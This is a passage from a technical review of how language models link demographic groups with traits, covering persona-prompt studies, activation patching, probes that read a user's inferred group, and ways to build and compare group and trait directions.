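| Source of answers | Match with human correlations, single questions | Match, questions grouped into 12 topics |
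|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Fine-tuning came closer to the human answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups, but persona prompts did somewhat better on the correlations. Neither method came near the human ceiling. Since the study used only ten groups and one small model, the ranking of the two methods may not hold for other groups or models.

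Fine-tuning made the answers more varied than those of the unmodified model, while persona prompts made them less varied and often produced the same response all 500 times. Williams and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards a stereotype. The collapse would not show up in a test that reports only a group's average, because an average agreeableness of 4 out of 5 could mean that the simulated women differ as much as real women do, or that they all score 4.

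The clearest recent evidence comes from reactions to news. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano, all small or inexpensive models. Each model reacted to 600 headlines, half of them false, as twelve personas that combined three races, two genders and two ages. The model chose a positive, neutral or negative option on each of six scales, such as calm to angry and confident to confused. The researchers presented the options in all six possible orders and kept an answer only if it was the same in at least four of them. They ran everything twice, with and without a label stating whether the headline was true.

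Of 84 significant differences between Black and White personas, 82 showed more negative emotion for the Black persona. The median odds ratio was 0.59 on the 558 of 600 headlines that had nothing to do with race, immigration or policing, almost the same as the 0.61 on the others. An odds ratio of 0.59 means that if a White persona had a 50% chance of giving a more positive rating, a Black persona would have about a 37% chance. A gap that persists across unrelated topics looks more like a trait, a general disposition to anger or fear, than a response to particular events, which might have been reasonable for headlines about racism or policing.

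Telling the models that a headline was false made most of them much more positive but did not reliably close the gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the racial gap in confidence grew from 0.14 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude was the exception. When told that a headline was false, it gave nearly the same ratings for every persona on four of the six scales and rated Black personas slightly more positively on the other two. Results for age were mixed, and on true headlines GPT-5.4 mini and Claude rated 60-year-olds as mentally sharper than 25-year-olds.

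AlDahoul and colleagues had no human respondents, so they could not say how much the models' reactions differed from those of real people. Their prompts without a persona were also worded differently, so it is unclear whether the models made Black personas more negative than the default or White personas more positive.

### From the persona word to the answer

Behavioural tests don't show how one word in a prompt affects an answer much later. Poonia and Jain (2025) studied this in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, using three small models, mainly Llama 3.2 1B. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. In activation patching, a researcher copies the output of one of these components from one run of the model into another and measures the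 effect on the answer.

Poonia and Jain used prompts that differed by a single word, such as "Asian student" and "white student". For each pair of personas they selected exam questions that the model answered correctly as the first, A, and incorrectly as the second, B. They then repeated the run for B with one part's output taken from the run for A. The measure was the rise in the score of the right option minus the average rise across all four options:

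Δ = [s(right, patched) − s(right, B)] − [mean s(patched) − mean s(B)].

If the right option rose from 2.0 to 2.9 while the average rose from 1.5 to 1.7, Δ would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Subtracting the average excludes changes that raise all the options equally.

Across the ten pairs of personas, the largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and from attention in layers 9 to 11. Patching the first MLP at the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every token. The early MLPs had almost no direct effect on the output, so their influence must have passed through later layers. They probably add associations to the persona word, and attention in the middle layers then carries the result towards the answer.

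Another experiment supports this link. Five of the twelve attention heads with the strongest effects attended more to words for race than to other persona words. (Heads are units that work in parallel within an attention layer.) When the researchers replaced the early MLP output for a racial persona with that for a persona such as "good student", these heads attended less to the persona word.

The persona word appears important partly because it is the only difference between the two prompts. Poonia and Jain also argue that patching from a neutral persona improved the answers because it removed a bias. But they selected questions that the model got right with the neutral persona, so we would expect some improvement whatever the cause. Over all the questions, the persona effects were tiny. Personas with negative attributes lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.0027 relative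 to positive ones, and the results for race showed no clear pattern. The study therefore traces how a persona word influences an answer, but does not show that a racial stereotype acts through the same layers and tokens. It does suggest looking for a stereotype at the group word in the early layers and at later tokens from the middle layers onwards.

### Groups combined with unexpected opinions

In the experiments so far, the prompt named a group but left the trait open, so the model had to fill it in. A stricter test specifies both, giving a persona an opinion that is unusual for its group. If the model reverts to the group's usual opinion, the group and the trait are entangled, because the group has changed something the prompt had fixed.

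Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona such as a political liberal who supports more military spending incongruous. Such people are common. Among Americans who identify as liberal or conservative, 44.5% hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The researchers took opinions on 60 topics from American surveys and paired them with liberals and conservatives, Black and White people, or men and women. Seven models wrote statements for each persona. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its judgments closely matched those of human raters.

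The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

| Topics | Opinion only, no group | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Compared with the column without a group, a matching group made almost no difference to the score, while a mismatched one lowered it by about 6 to 16 percentage points. This comparison makes the result convincing, because without it the gap between matching and mismatched groups could have meant that a matching group helps the model to express an opinion. The models sometimes wrote in favour of the view the prompt had told them to oppose.

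The political results are the least surprising, because "liberal" already describes someone's opinions, so a prompt that pairs it with an opinion unusual for liberals partly contradicts itself. The results for race and gender are closer to stereotyping in the usual sense, and they varied by model. For GPT-3.5, the most capable of the seven, the gap between typical and unusual opinions was 1.3 points for race and slightly reversed for gender. This model could therefore name a group and still express an opinion unusual for it, which counts against the claim that groups and their typical opinions are inseparable in general. However, it also wrote the least varied statements of the seven.

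These models are old, and newer evidence is harder to interpret. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters the backstories of real survey respondents, many of whom held opinions unusual for people like them. With prompting alone, the models chose the respondent's actual answer 27% to 29% of the time. A training method designed for this raised the figure to between 38% and 41%. The low scores may not be due to group stereotypes, though. On politics, all three models scored exactly 13.8% with prompting alone, which suggests they gave much the same default answers whatever the backstory. A researcher would have to check whether the wrong answers differ between groups to tell default answers from stereotypes.

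Two studies of users rather than personas suggest that explicit information weakens stereotypes without eliminating them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models made unsupported inferences about a user. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for those who contradicted one, and every model had a higher rate for users who fitted a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) had users state their group and then mention things stereotypically associated with another group. Stating the group reduced the influence of the stereotyped content, but the models still made some assumptions that conflicted with the stated group.

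The published tests mostly concern opinions, but the same design can be used to test traits. A researcher could compare "a 75-year-old with an excellent memory" with "a person with an excellent memory" and count how often each character forgets something in an open-ended conversation. A third version, "a 25-year-old with an excellent memory", would show whether any difference is specific to old age.

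### Writing personas for surveys and role-play

A prompt should name a group when membership itself affects the right answer, as with pension eligibility, or when the purpose is to measure what the model associates with the group. In most other cases, the group stands in for more specific traits, which the prompt can state directly. A designer who wants to test a website on "an elderly woman" may need someone who reads small text with difficulty, has never filled in a form online and checks every figure twice. The prompt can describe these traits without mentioning age, since people of any age can have them.

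If a prompt doesn't specify a group, the model may still assign one. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models received only a set of answers to a personality test and invented a person to match. GPT-4o made 29% of these people non-binary, while Llama 3.1 70B made 33% of them politically conservative. A useful check is to ask the model to describe the character's background after the conversation and see whether the same group keeps turning up.

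When a prompt has to name a demographic group, it should also state any trait or ability that matters to the task. The success of "a physically disabled historian" suggests that stating specific expertise works better than a general warning against stereotypes. Facts about a person's life may not be enough. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), caregivers talked to a simulated person with Down syndrome whose answers drew on reference documents. They found the practical content accurate, but the character's speech was too formal and rehearsed, and he was relentlessly positive, which is a familiar stereotype. A better prompt would probably also describe the character's manner, for example that he uses short sentences, gets annoyed when people rush him and is sometimes bored.

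For simulated surveys, the interview format is the best supported of those tested so far. Lutz and colleagues still advise against replacing human respondents, even with the better formats, and the mismatch in correlations and the loss of variety support that advice. It is more defensible to use simulated respondents to try out a questionnaire before real people answer it. Anyone who reports simulated answers should give the exact persona wording and compare both the averages and the spread of answers with data from real members of the group. Running the same detailed description with and without the group label also takes little extra work. If the answers differ on questions that the description already settles, the label should be removed.

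## Reading groups and traits from a model's activations

Running a persona with and without its group label shows whether the label changes a model's answers. It doesn't show what the model has inferred about a user who never mentioned a group. To find out, researchers train a probe and convert its reading, w·h + b, into a probability:

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

A reading of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a reading of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels on a set of example conversations.

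### How to train a probe for the user's group

The examples need correct labels, and the simplest way to get them is to write conversations in which users state their group. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this in December 2025 for four open models: Magistral 24B (French), Qwen3 14B (Chinese), and the American models GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B. Their probes covered gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor).

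Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 dialogues, spread evenly over all combinations of these attributes. Without that balance, a probe for class could score well by detecting race, for example if most of the poor users were Black. Each dialogue also mentions a decoy, a second person with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. They added 500 questions that contain no personal information, such as programming tasks, and translated a quarter of all prompts into ten languages.

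They then ran every prompt through each model and saved the last token's activation at every layer. In these models, a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole message. They trained a separate probe for each attribute at each layer, penalizing large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

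The most informative layer depends on the model and the concept. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found it by cross-validation. They trained a probe on four fifths of the dialogues, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing. The best layer was 20 of 40 in Magistral, 33 of 40 in Qwen3, 13 of 24 in GPT-OSS and 13 of 16 in OLMo. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) found that personas with different values and beliefs produced large differences only in the final third of the layers. Researchers should therefore try every layer, then measure the final score on fresh data, because the highest of 40 scores is partly luck.

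The usual score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve). For gender, it is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability of "woman" to a random woman than to a random man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC exceeded 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models and exceeded 0.92 in OLMo. It stayed high when users only implied their group ("as a father") and when the decoy was more confusing, as in a message from a pregnant user about a poor Black man who gave her his seat. It fell very little over the five turns after the user's introduction.

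All these users had practically stated their group, so the scores mainly confirm that the training worked. The better test is again to try the probe on cues that were not in its training data.

### Names, jobs and favourite sports

When tested on names in Magistral, the probes almost perfectly separated common male first names from common female ones (AUC 0.989), and surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans (AUC 0.984).

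Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 25 messages for each of 50 occupations and compared the probe readings with US labour statistics. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The class results are noticeably weaker in two of the models. This may be because pay is only a rough guide to whether someone is rich, or because these models associate jobs with gender more strongly than with wealth.

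The associations extend to foods, clothes, music and vehicles. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used ratings from 398 Americans of how feminine, White or rich 59 such items seemed. For every pair of items that people rated clearly differently, they checked whether the probe put the two in the same order as people did. In GPT-OSS, the order matched for about 80% of pairs on gender and race, and for 68% on class. The class results were little better than chance for clothes (51%) and music (53%).

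The decoys in training make the probes more likely to respond to the user and not to anyone else in the text. But those decoys had explicit labels, and the probes may respond differently to an occupation. A researcher could compare "I'm a nurse" with "My neighbour is a nurse". If both raise the probe's estimated probability that the user is a woman, the probe is picking up an association with the word "nurse", much as the old word embeddings did, and the model may have inferred nothing about the user.

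OLMo's training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look for the source of the associations. From a random sample of 10 billion tokens, they took a thousand passages for each job and sport and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. GPT-5's labels agreed closely with a human's on a subset of 250. The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports, as we would expect if the model learned the associations from its text. A stronger test would be to train a model on altered text and see whether the readings change, but that would be expensive even for a model this small.

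### GPT-5's career advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether such associations affect advice. They asked GPT-5 to choose a job for the user from each of 200 pairs, each with one stereotypically male job and one stereotypically female job. When the question began "as a man" or "as a woman", more than 98% of the time GPT-5 declined to choose and asked for more information. It did answer when the question left out gender and the system prompt mentioned, as a remembered fact about the user, a sport that the probes associated with men or with women.

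The paper reports 82.7% for male-associated sports and 62.5% for female-associated ones, but describes the figures in two ways. In the results section, both are the share of answers that recommended the stereotypically male job. In the methods section and a figure caption, they are the share of answers that matched the stereotype, which would make 62.5% the share that recommended the stereotypically female job.

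The second description is probably right. The paper presents GPT-OSS as showing similar stereotyping when users stated their gender, with figures of 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women. If both figures counted male jobs, GPT-OSS would have recommended them only 6 points more often to men than to women, much less than the 20-point gap for GPT-5 on the same reading. On the second description, GPT-5 recommended the male job 82.7% of the time after a male-associated sport and 37.5% of the time after a female-associated one, a gap of 45 points, compared with 30 points for GPT-OSS.

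A test that relied on stated gender would have missed this effect. Gender may not explain all of it, though. Someone who boxes may seem better suited to physical work for reasons unrelated to gender, and GPT-5's activations are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check which gender the model inferred. The evidence from open models is more direct, because adding the gender direction to their activations moved their guesses about the user's first name between "Max" and "Luna".

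### When hobbies contradict a stated identity

In the GPT-5 test, the sport was the only clue to the user's gender. But a user may state one gender and then mention hobbies that people associate with another. *Reading Between the Prompts* tested this in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with 14,000 conversations built from templates. Each user began with a greeting that sometimes stated an age group, gender, race or social class. Six rounds of questions followed about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. The probes had a "no information" class, so they didn't have to assign every user to a group.

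When users had not stated a race, stereotypically Asian topics raised the share of conversations that Gemma's probe classified as "Asian" from 7.4% to 98.8%. In Llama, the share rose from 0 to 24.6%. The neutral conversations are essential for comparison because the probes had been trained only on greetings and became less reliable as conversations went on. For example, the age probes in Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" even when topics were neutral.

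Some of the items were traits, such as laziness as a stereotype of users of low social class. The association therefore also runs from trait to group, the reverse of what persona prompts test. The conversations mixed traits with foods and hobbies at random, so the results don't show how much the traits contributed.

Even when users stated their group, the probes often predicted the stereotyped group instead. For several groups, including White users and users with stereotypically Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. The models seldom named the stereotyped group when asked direct questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user, were more revealing. When stereotypes conflicted with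 the user's stated gender, Gemma's replies mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

The researchers then corrected the model by steering it at several layers along the probe's weights for the stated group. Afterwards, the stated group was the model's most probable completion of "I think the race of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The steering strength must be chosen carefully, because at high values the replies contained only the name of the group.

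The same method failed for users who had not stated a group. Steering towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group more often in reply to indirect questions. A plausible reason is that the probe learned the "no information" class from bland greetings. Its weights would then represent the difference between a bland greeting and one that states an identity, and adding them would not remove the effect of the user's hobbies on the activation.

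### Real conversations

Templated conversations contain many cues, whereas real users may reveal very little. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 34,500 real conversations from two collections, whose users had reported their own demographics. The probes for Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B usually beat simple guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights all groups equally, whatever their size. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50.

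Asking a model directly to name the group worked no better. Gender and English proficiency were the only two of seven attributes for which Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group.

A low score can mean that the model ignores the available clues or that the conversation contains few. Garg proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the text achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full text:

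share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose that counting words identifies a user's gender 60% of the time and that a perfect reader could do so 75% of the time. A probe with 70% accuracy then achieves (70 − 60) / (75 − 60), or two thirds, of the possible improvement over word counting. Nobody knows how accurate a perfect reader would be on these real conversations, but asking people to read them and guess the users' demographics would give a rough estimate.

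Neplenbroek and colleagues also added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations, and found that a conversation's topic predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Salary recommendations were higher in conversations about luxury travel and lower in those about job hunting. The largest significant gap between groups was $883, while individual conversations could differ by $20,000. Topic partly reflects group, since younger users talk more about looking for work. But adding topic to the statistical model reduced the influence of demographic features by only about 15%, so topic doesn't account for most of the small group differences.

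Given these results, it is risky to assume that the near-perfect scores from scripted dialogues would hold for deployed chatbots. But the results apply only to single conversations, and an assistant that remembers a user's name, job and hobbies has much more information about that user.

### Probes for warmth and competence

A researcher can train a probe for a trait in the same way, except that there are no census records of how friendly people are. *Artificial Impressions* gets around this by having each model write its own examples. The researchers took 131 words for high or low warmth and 104 for high or low competence, and asked three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to write a message to a chatbot from, say, a "friendly and meticulous" user. They used each word alone and each pair in both orders, with ten messages every time:

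10 × (2 × 131 × 104 + 131 + 104) = 274,830 messages per model.

Four people compared pairs of these messages, and their judgments of which writer seemed warmer or more competent mostly matched the original words.

The researchers first gave each message back to the model that had written it and asked for an impression of "me", the user. The answers matched the original trait 48% to 52% of the time for warmth and 52% to 57% for competence, where chance is 50%. The models called almost everyone warm and competent. Chat training may be the cause, because versions of the models without it did not consistently do the same. When asked about the author of a text, with no suggestion that the author was present, Llama 3.1 8B reached 81% for warmth.

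The probes did better, with accuracies of 80% to 90% for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence. At most layers they also beat a classifier that only counted words, although word counts did fairly well for warmth, since rude messages contain rude words. A model's statement that it has a good impression of a user is therefore poor evidence of how it represents that user internally.

The researchers then applied the probes to 2,000 real messages to chatbots and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, rate the replies. Messages with higher warmth and competence readings received better replies. The odds of a higher quality rating were 1.6 to 2.9 times as high for a message the probe rated as certainly warm as for one it rated as certainly cold. The equivalent range for competence was 1.4 to 2.5. Replies to messages at the top of the competence scale also contained 50% to 69% fewer hedging words than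 replies to those at the bottom.

The message itself could explain these correlations. A vague, badly phrased question is hard to answer well and also makes its writer seem less competent. To test whether the model's representation of the trait affects the reply, a researcher would have to change that representation while keeping the message the same.

The evidence for a link to demographic groups comes from tests on African American Language, the variety of English associated with many Black Americans. In Llama 3.1 8B, tweets with stronger features of this variety had lower readings for competence (correlation −0.52) and warmth (−0.32). Such tweets might also differ in subject and tone, so the researchers repeated the test with texts that existed in both African American Language and the English of White Americans. The versions in African American Language again had lower readings, much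 lower for competence and slightly lower for warmth.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a cue for a group shifts a trait reading inside a model, but the probe may have learned to treat any non-standard spelling as a sign of incompetence. When Llama wrote messages from incompetent users, it filled them with misspellings and casual forms such as "gonna", some of which are also common in written African American Language. This would still harm Black users if the reading affected the replies, but the association would be with spelling rather than race. Adding similar misspellings to the White versions would help distinguish the effect of spelling from that of race.

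### Whether the probe detects the group or the cue

Race cues in medical notes show the same problem clearly. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained one set of probes on sentences that state a patient's race and another on sentences that only hint at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. They did this for Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To interpret each probe's direction, they multiplied it by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into word scores, then listed the highest-scoring words.

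The directions from explicit statements mostly gave the names of groups, such as "Asian", "African" and "black", while those from hints gave places. For Black patients, the places included Haiti, the Caribbean and Nigeria. For White patients, they were mainly Russia and Moscow, because Russian was the most common language in the notes that hinted at a White patient. The "White" probe had therefore largely learned to detect Russians and would probably miss a White patient from Ohio.

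Hu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons (units within the MLPs) that push activations along these directions. One neuron in Qwen that aligned with the explicit direction for Black patients had "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation" among its top words, and several others had words about slavery. A direction for a racial group can therefore overlap with components for the group's history and for hostility towards the group, as well as for any traits.

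When testing a probe on a new kind of cue, it helps to test a simple text classifier on the same transfer. In Garg's analysis of probes for true and false statements, a text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers did no better than chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 97%. The comparison is less reassuring for user attributes. Text classifiers trained on GPT-3.5's role-played conversations still scored 76% for gender and 88% for age on Llama-2-Chat's conversations, so much of the telltale wording remained even when the author changed.

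### Information that the model does not use

A probe may correctly detect a group that doesn't affect the model's answer. Hu and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked the models to guess patients' race from the indirect notes. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Its neurons for indirect Asian cues were consistently active, while its neurons for explicit Asian labels had a negative average activation. Yet reversing and amplifying the output of the explicit-label neurons corrected more errors than doing the same to the indirect-cue neurons. At the weakest of the three settings, intervening on the explicit-label neurons corrected about 80% of Llama's errors in the sample.

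High activation is therefore a poor indicator of influence. The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the model had only three options, and an intervention that stops it from writing "Asian" leaves two, one of which is correct.

Opinion surveys allow a more systematic comparison. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, separates three properties of group information in Mistral 7B. The information is readable if a probe can extract it, faithful if the arrangement of groups inside the model matches their real differences, and used if it affects the model's answers. To measure faithfulness, Robbani took 169 combined groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, and calculated how differently the two groups in each pair had answered real survey questions. Robbani then correlated these differences with the distances between the same groups' activations. A high correlation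 means that groups that answer differently also tend to be far apart in the model.

A single attention head in layer 11 showed a significant correlation for all six types of group. After a correction for searching 1,089 locations, the best correlations were about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income. They were only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion, where the result also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Similarity between the group names explained some of these correlations but not most, except perhaps for race and religion.

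The answers hardly reflected this information. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt brought the model's predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to those of the new group, compared with an average error of 0.37. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 percentage points in reality and by 1.7 in the model's predictions. However, this measure counts only movement towards the group's real opinions, so a model that moved towards a false stereotype of the group could appear unaffected by the identity.

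Robbani also patched activations between groups, using all of a layer's attention heads at once. The effect was clearest for race combined with political ideology, one of the types with the least faithful arrangement. For age and party, one of the types with the most faithful arrangement, the effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Patching the faithful head alone never produced a reliable shift in the right direction, and for race and religion it did worse in all 12 pairs of groups than patching random heads did.

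A faithful representation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses it, at least in Mistral. It is harder to say whether the model doesn't use the information at all. Each patch changed only one layer, and other layers may carry copies of the same information. The test covered only 12 pairs of groups for each type. It also read the model's answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and the groups might make more difference to what the model writes freely.

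In film recommendations, by contrast, there is good evidence that models use this information. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as slang, food or a festival, and gave them to five models. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations in every model, but cues suggesting a White user changed them in none. The more a cue changed the activations, the more the recommendations tended to change, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for one cue in Llama 3 8B.

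That correlation is only suggestive, since any large change to the activations is likely to change the output. Stronger evidence comes from removing the direction of the change, which reduced the cue's influence, often by more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. When a conversation contained cues for two attributes, the researchers could sometimes remove one without disturbing the other, depending on the model and the attribute. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect on safety decisions, where changing a model's representation of the user's intent changed whether it refused an identical request.

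An intervention along a probe's direction can also fail when the model does use the information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this with the birth years of famous people in Llama-2 7B, for which earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answers. If a new probe predicts birth years well but its direction has no effect, the problem must be the probe. Training can make a probe rely on any feature that predicts the label, including features that later layers don't use, and probes without a penalty on large weights are especially likely to do this. So before concluding that a model doesn't use a group concept, a researcher should try a direction built in another way, such as the difference between the average activations for two groups.

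## Building a group direction and comparing it with trait directions

Computing the difference between two groups' average activations requires only a set of texts for each group and a subtraction. This direction captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, so the choice of texts largely determines what it contains.

### Two recipes for a group direction

The simpler recipe, for gender, has four steps:

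1. Write one set of sentences about women and another about men that match in every other way.
2. Run each sentence through the model and save the last token's activation at every layer.
3. At each layer, subtract the average activation for men from the average for women.
4. Choose a layer. Researchers have usually steered the model with each layer's vector in turn and kept the most effective one.

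This recipe counts every sentence equally, even if the model barely registers the gender in some of them. Cyberey and colleagues instead weight each sentence by how strongly the model assigns it a gender. They ask the model which gender the sentence indicates and calculate

s = P(female) − P(male),

where each probability adds up words such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". Sentences with s above 0.05 form the female set, those below −0.05 form the male set, and the rest are neutral. With h₀ as the average activation of the neutral sentences, the vector for the female set is

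v_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s.

A sentence with s = 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much as one with s = 0.1. The researchers calculate v_M from the male set in the same way, scale both vectors to length 1, and subtract v_M from v_F. Because they scale before subtracting, each vector has to measure a departure from neutral text. Without the scaling, the neutral offset h₀ would cancel out in the subtraction.

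They chose the layer without steering, by measuring how often the vector indicated the wrong gender on new sentences and weighting errors on strongly gendered sentences more heavily. At the chosen layers, the vector's readings correlated with s more strongly than the simpler method's did in six of eight models, and equally strongly in the other two. The largest improvement was in Qwen-7B, from 0.69 to 0.88.

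The zero point of such a direction may not carry over to other texts. When Cyberey and colleagues had Qwen-1.8B fill in missing pronouns, the readings still had a 0.82 correlation with the model's choices, but most sentences fell on the female side of zero. Subtracting the average activation for the new task improved the results.

The weighted recipe is riskier for measuring entanglement because it sorts sentences by the model's own predictions. A sentence that states no gender can enter the female set because it describes someone gentle. The direction then includes whatever leads the model to answer "female", including stereotypes. The simpler recipe is safer as long as the researcher assigns the labels and matches the texts.

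### A recipe for traits

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds trait directions with the persona-vector method, which other researchers introduced in 2025. Given a description of a trait, such as carelessness, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair is meant to elicit the trait and the other its opposite. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. The trait direction is the average activation over the answers that express the trait, minus the average over those that suppress it. The researchers use the other half of the questions to check that adding the direction changes how strongly the answers express the trait, which a judge model scores from 0 to 100.

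The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. Qwen2.5 7B scored 2.8 for carelessness without steering. Adding the carelessness vector raised the score to 84.4 at layer 20, but only to 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25.

This method averages activations over the tokens of an answer, whereas the group recipes take them from the last token of a prompt. A cosine between the two vectors would partly reflect that difference, so it is better to build both the same way. A researcher could keep the 40 questions and replace the trait prompts with "You are a woman" and "You are a man". The result would be a direction for the model's own persona, which may not match the direction for a user or for someone in a text.

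### How stereotyped texts contaminate a direction

If the sentences used to build a "female" direction also describe women as gentle, the direction will contain gentleness too. Cyberey and colleagues' sentences carry this risk because ChatGPT wrote them around words stereotypically associated with one gender. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) takes its gender vectors from the same collection. Such vectors may change a model's output well, but their cosine with a warmth direction would be weak evidence of whether the model itself connects women with warmth.

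A simplified calculation shows how large the problem can be. Let g be a pure gender direction and t a gentleness direction, both of length 1 and at right angles, in a model with no association between them. If 80% of the sentences about women and 20% of those about men mention gentleness, the difference between the averages is

g + (0.8 − 0.2)t = g + 0.6t.

Its cosine with t is 0.6 / √(1 + 0.6²), or 0.51, although the model has no stereotype at all.

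To prevent this, a researcher can pair every trait word equally often with each group, as in "The woman gave a gentle reply", "The man gave a gentle reply", and the same two sentences with "stern". The gentleness term then becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and any alignment that remains comes from the model's response to the words "woman" and "man". Occupations, topics and sentence lengths need to be balanced in the same way. Cyberey and colleagues used a collection that labels each sentence as fitting or contradicting the stereotype, so a balanced subset would be easy to draw from it.

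Two tests can help detect contamination. A judge model can score both sets of texts for the trait, and the averages should match. The researcher can also build one direction from stereotypical sentences only and another from counter-stereotypical ones, then average the two. Suppose the model itself adds 0.2t when "woman" replaces "man". The stereotypical sentences, in which all the women and none of the men are gentle, give g + 1.2t. The counter-stereotypical ones, which reverse this pattern, give g − 0.8t. The average is g + 0.2t, which recovers the model's own contribution. If the average had no t component, each direction's alignment with t would have come entirely from the texts.

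Trait directions can pick up demographic groups in the same way. A prompt that asks for compassion might lead the model to answer in the role of a mother, so it helps to search the answers for gendered words and family roles. Trait directions can also overlap with one another. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found in small models that the direction for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, aligned most strongly with the direction for extraversion. Planned further work includes using more varied texts to reduce such overlap.

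Balance is harder to achieve when the model writes the texts itself. If it writes more about family when playing a woman, the average activation over its answers will also reflect that topic. Recording activations while the model reads the same prewritten answers after each persona prompt can avoid this, because only the persona differs. Comparing the results with those from freely written answers would show how much of the alignment between group and trait directions depends on what the model writes about.

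### How to read a cosine

A cosine of 0.3 is far larger than is typical for two random vectors. The cosine between random vectors with d entries has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096.

Unlike random vectors, vectors taken from activations can share a large component for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Suppose a researcher builds two persona vectors by subtracting the default assistant's activation, c, from the activations for two personas, a and b. Even if a, b and c all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, (a − c)·(b − c) = 1 and both differences have length √2, so the shared baseline alone gives them a cosine of 1/2. This is a reason to subtract one group's activation from another's, such as that of 25-year-olds from that of 75-year-olds, instead of subtracting the default assistant's from each.

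Vectors for apparently different concepts can have high cosines. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors for critical and conciliatory roles. In Gemma, the judge vector had a cosine of 0.65 with the peacekeeper vector, higher than with either of the other critical roles.

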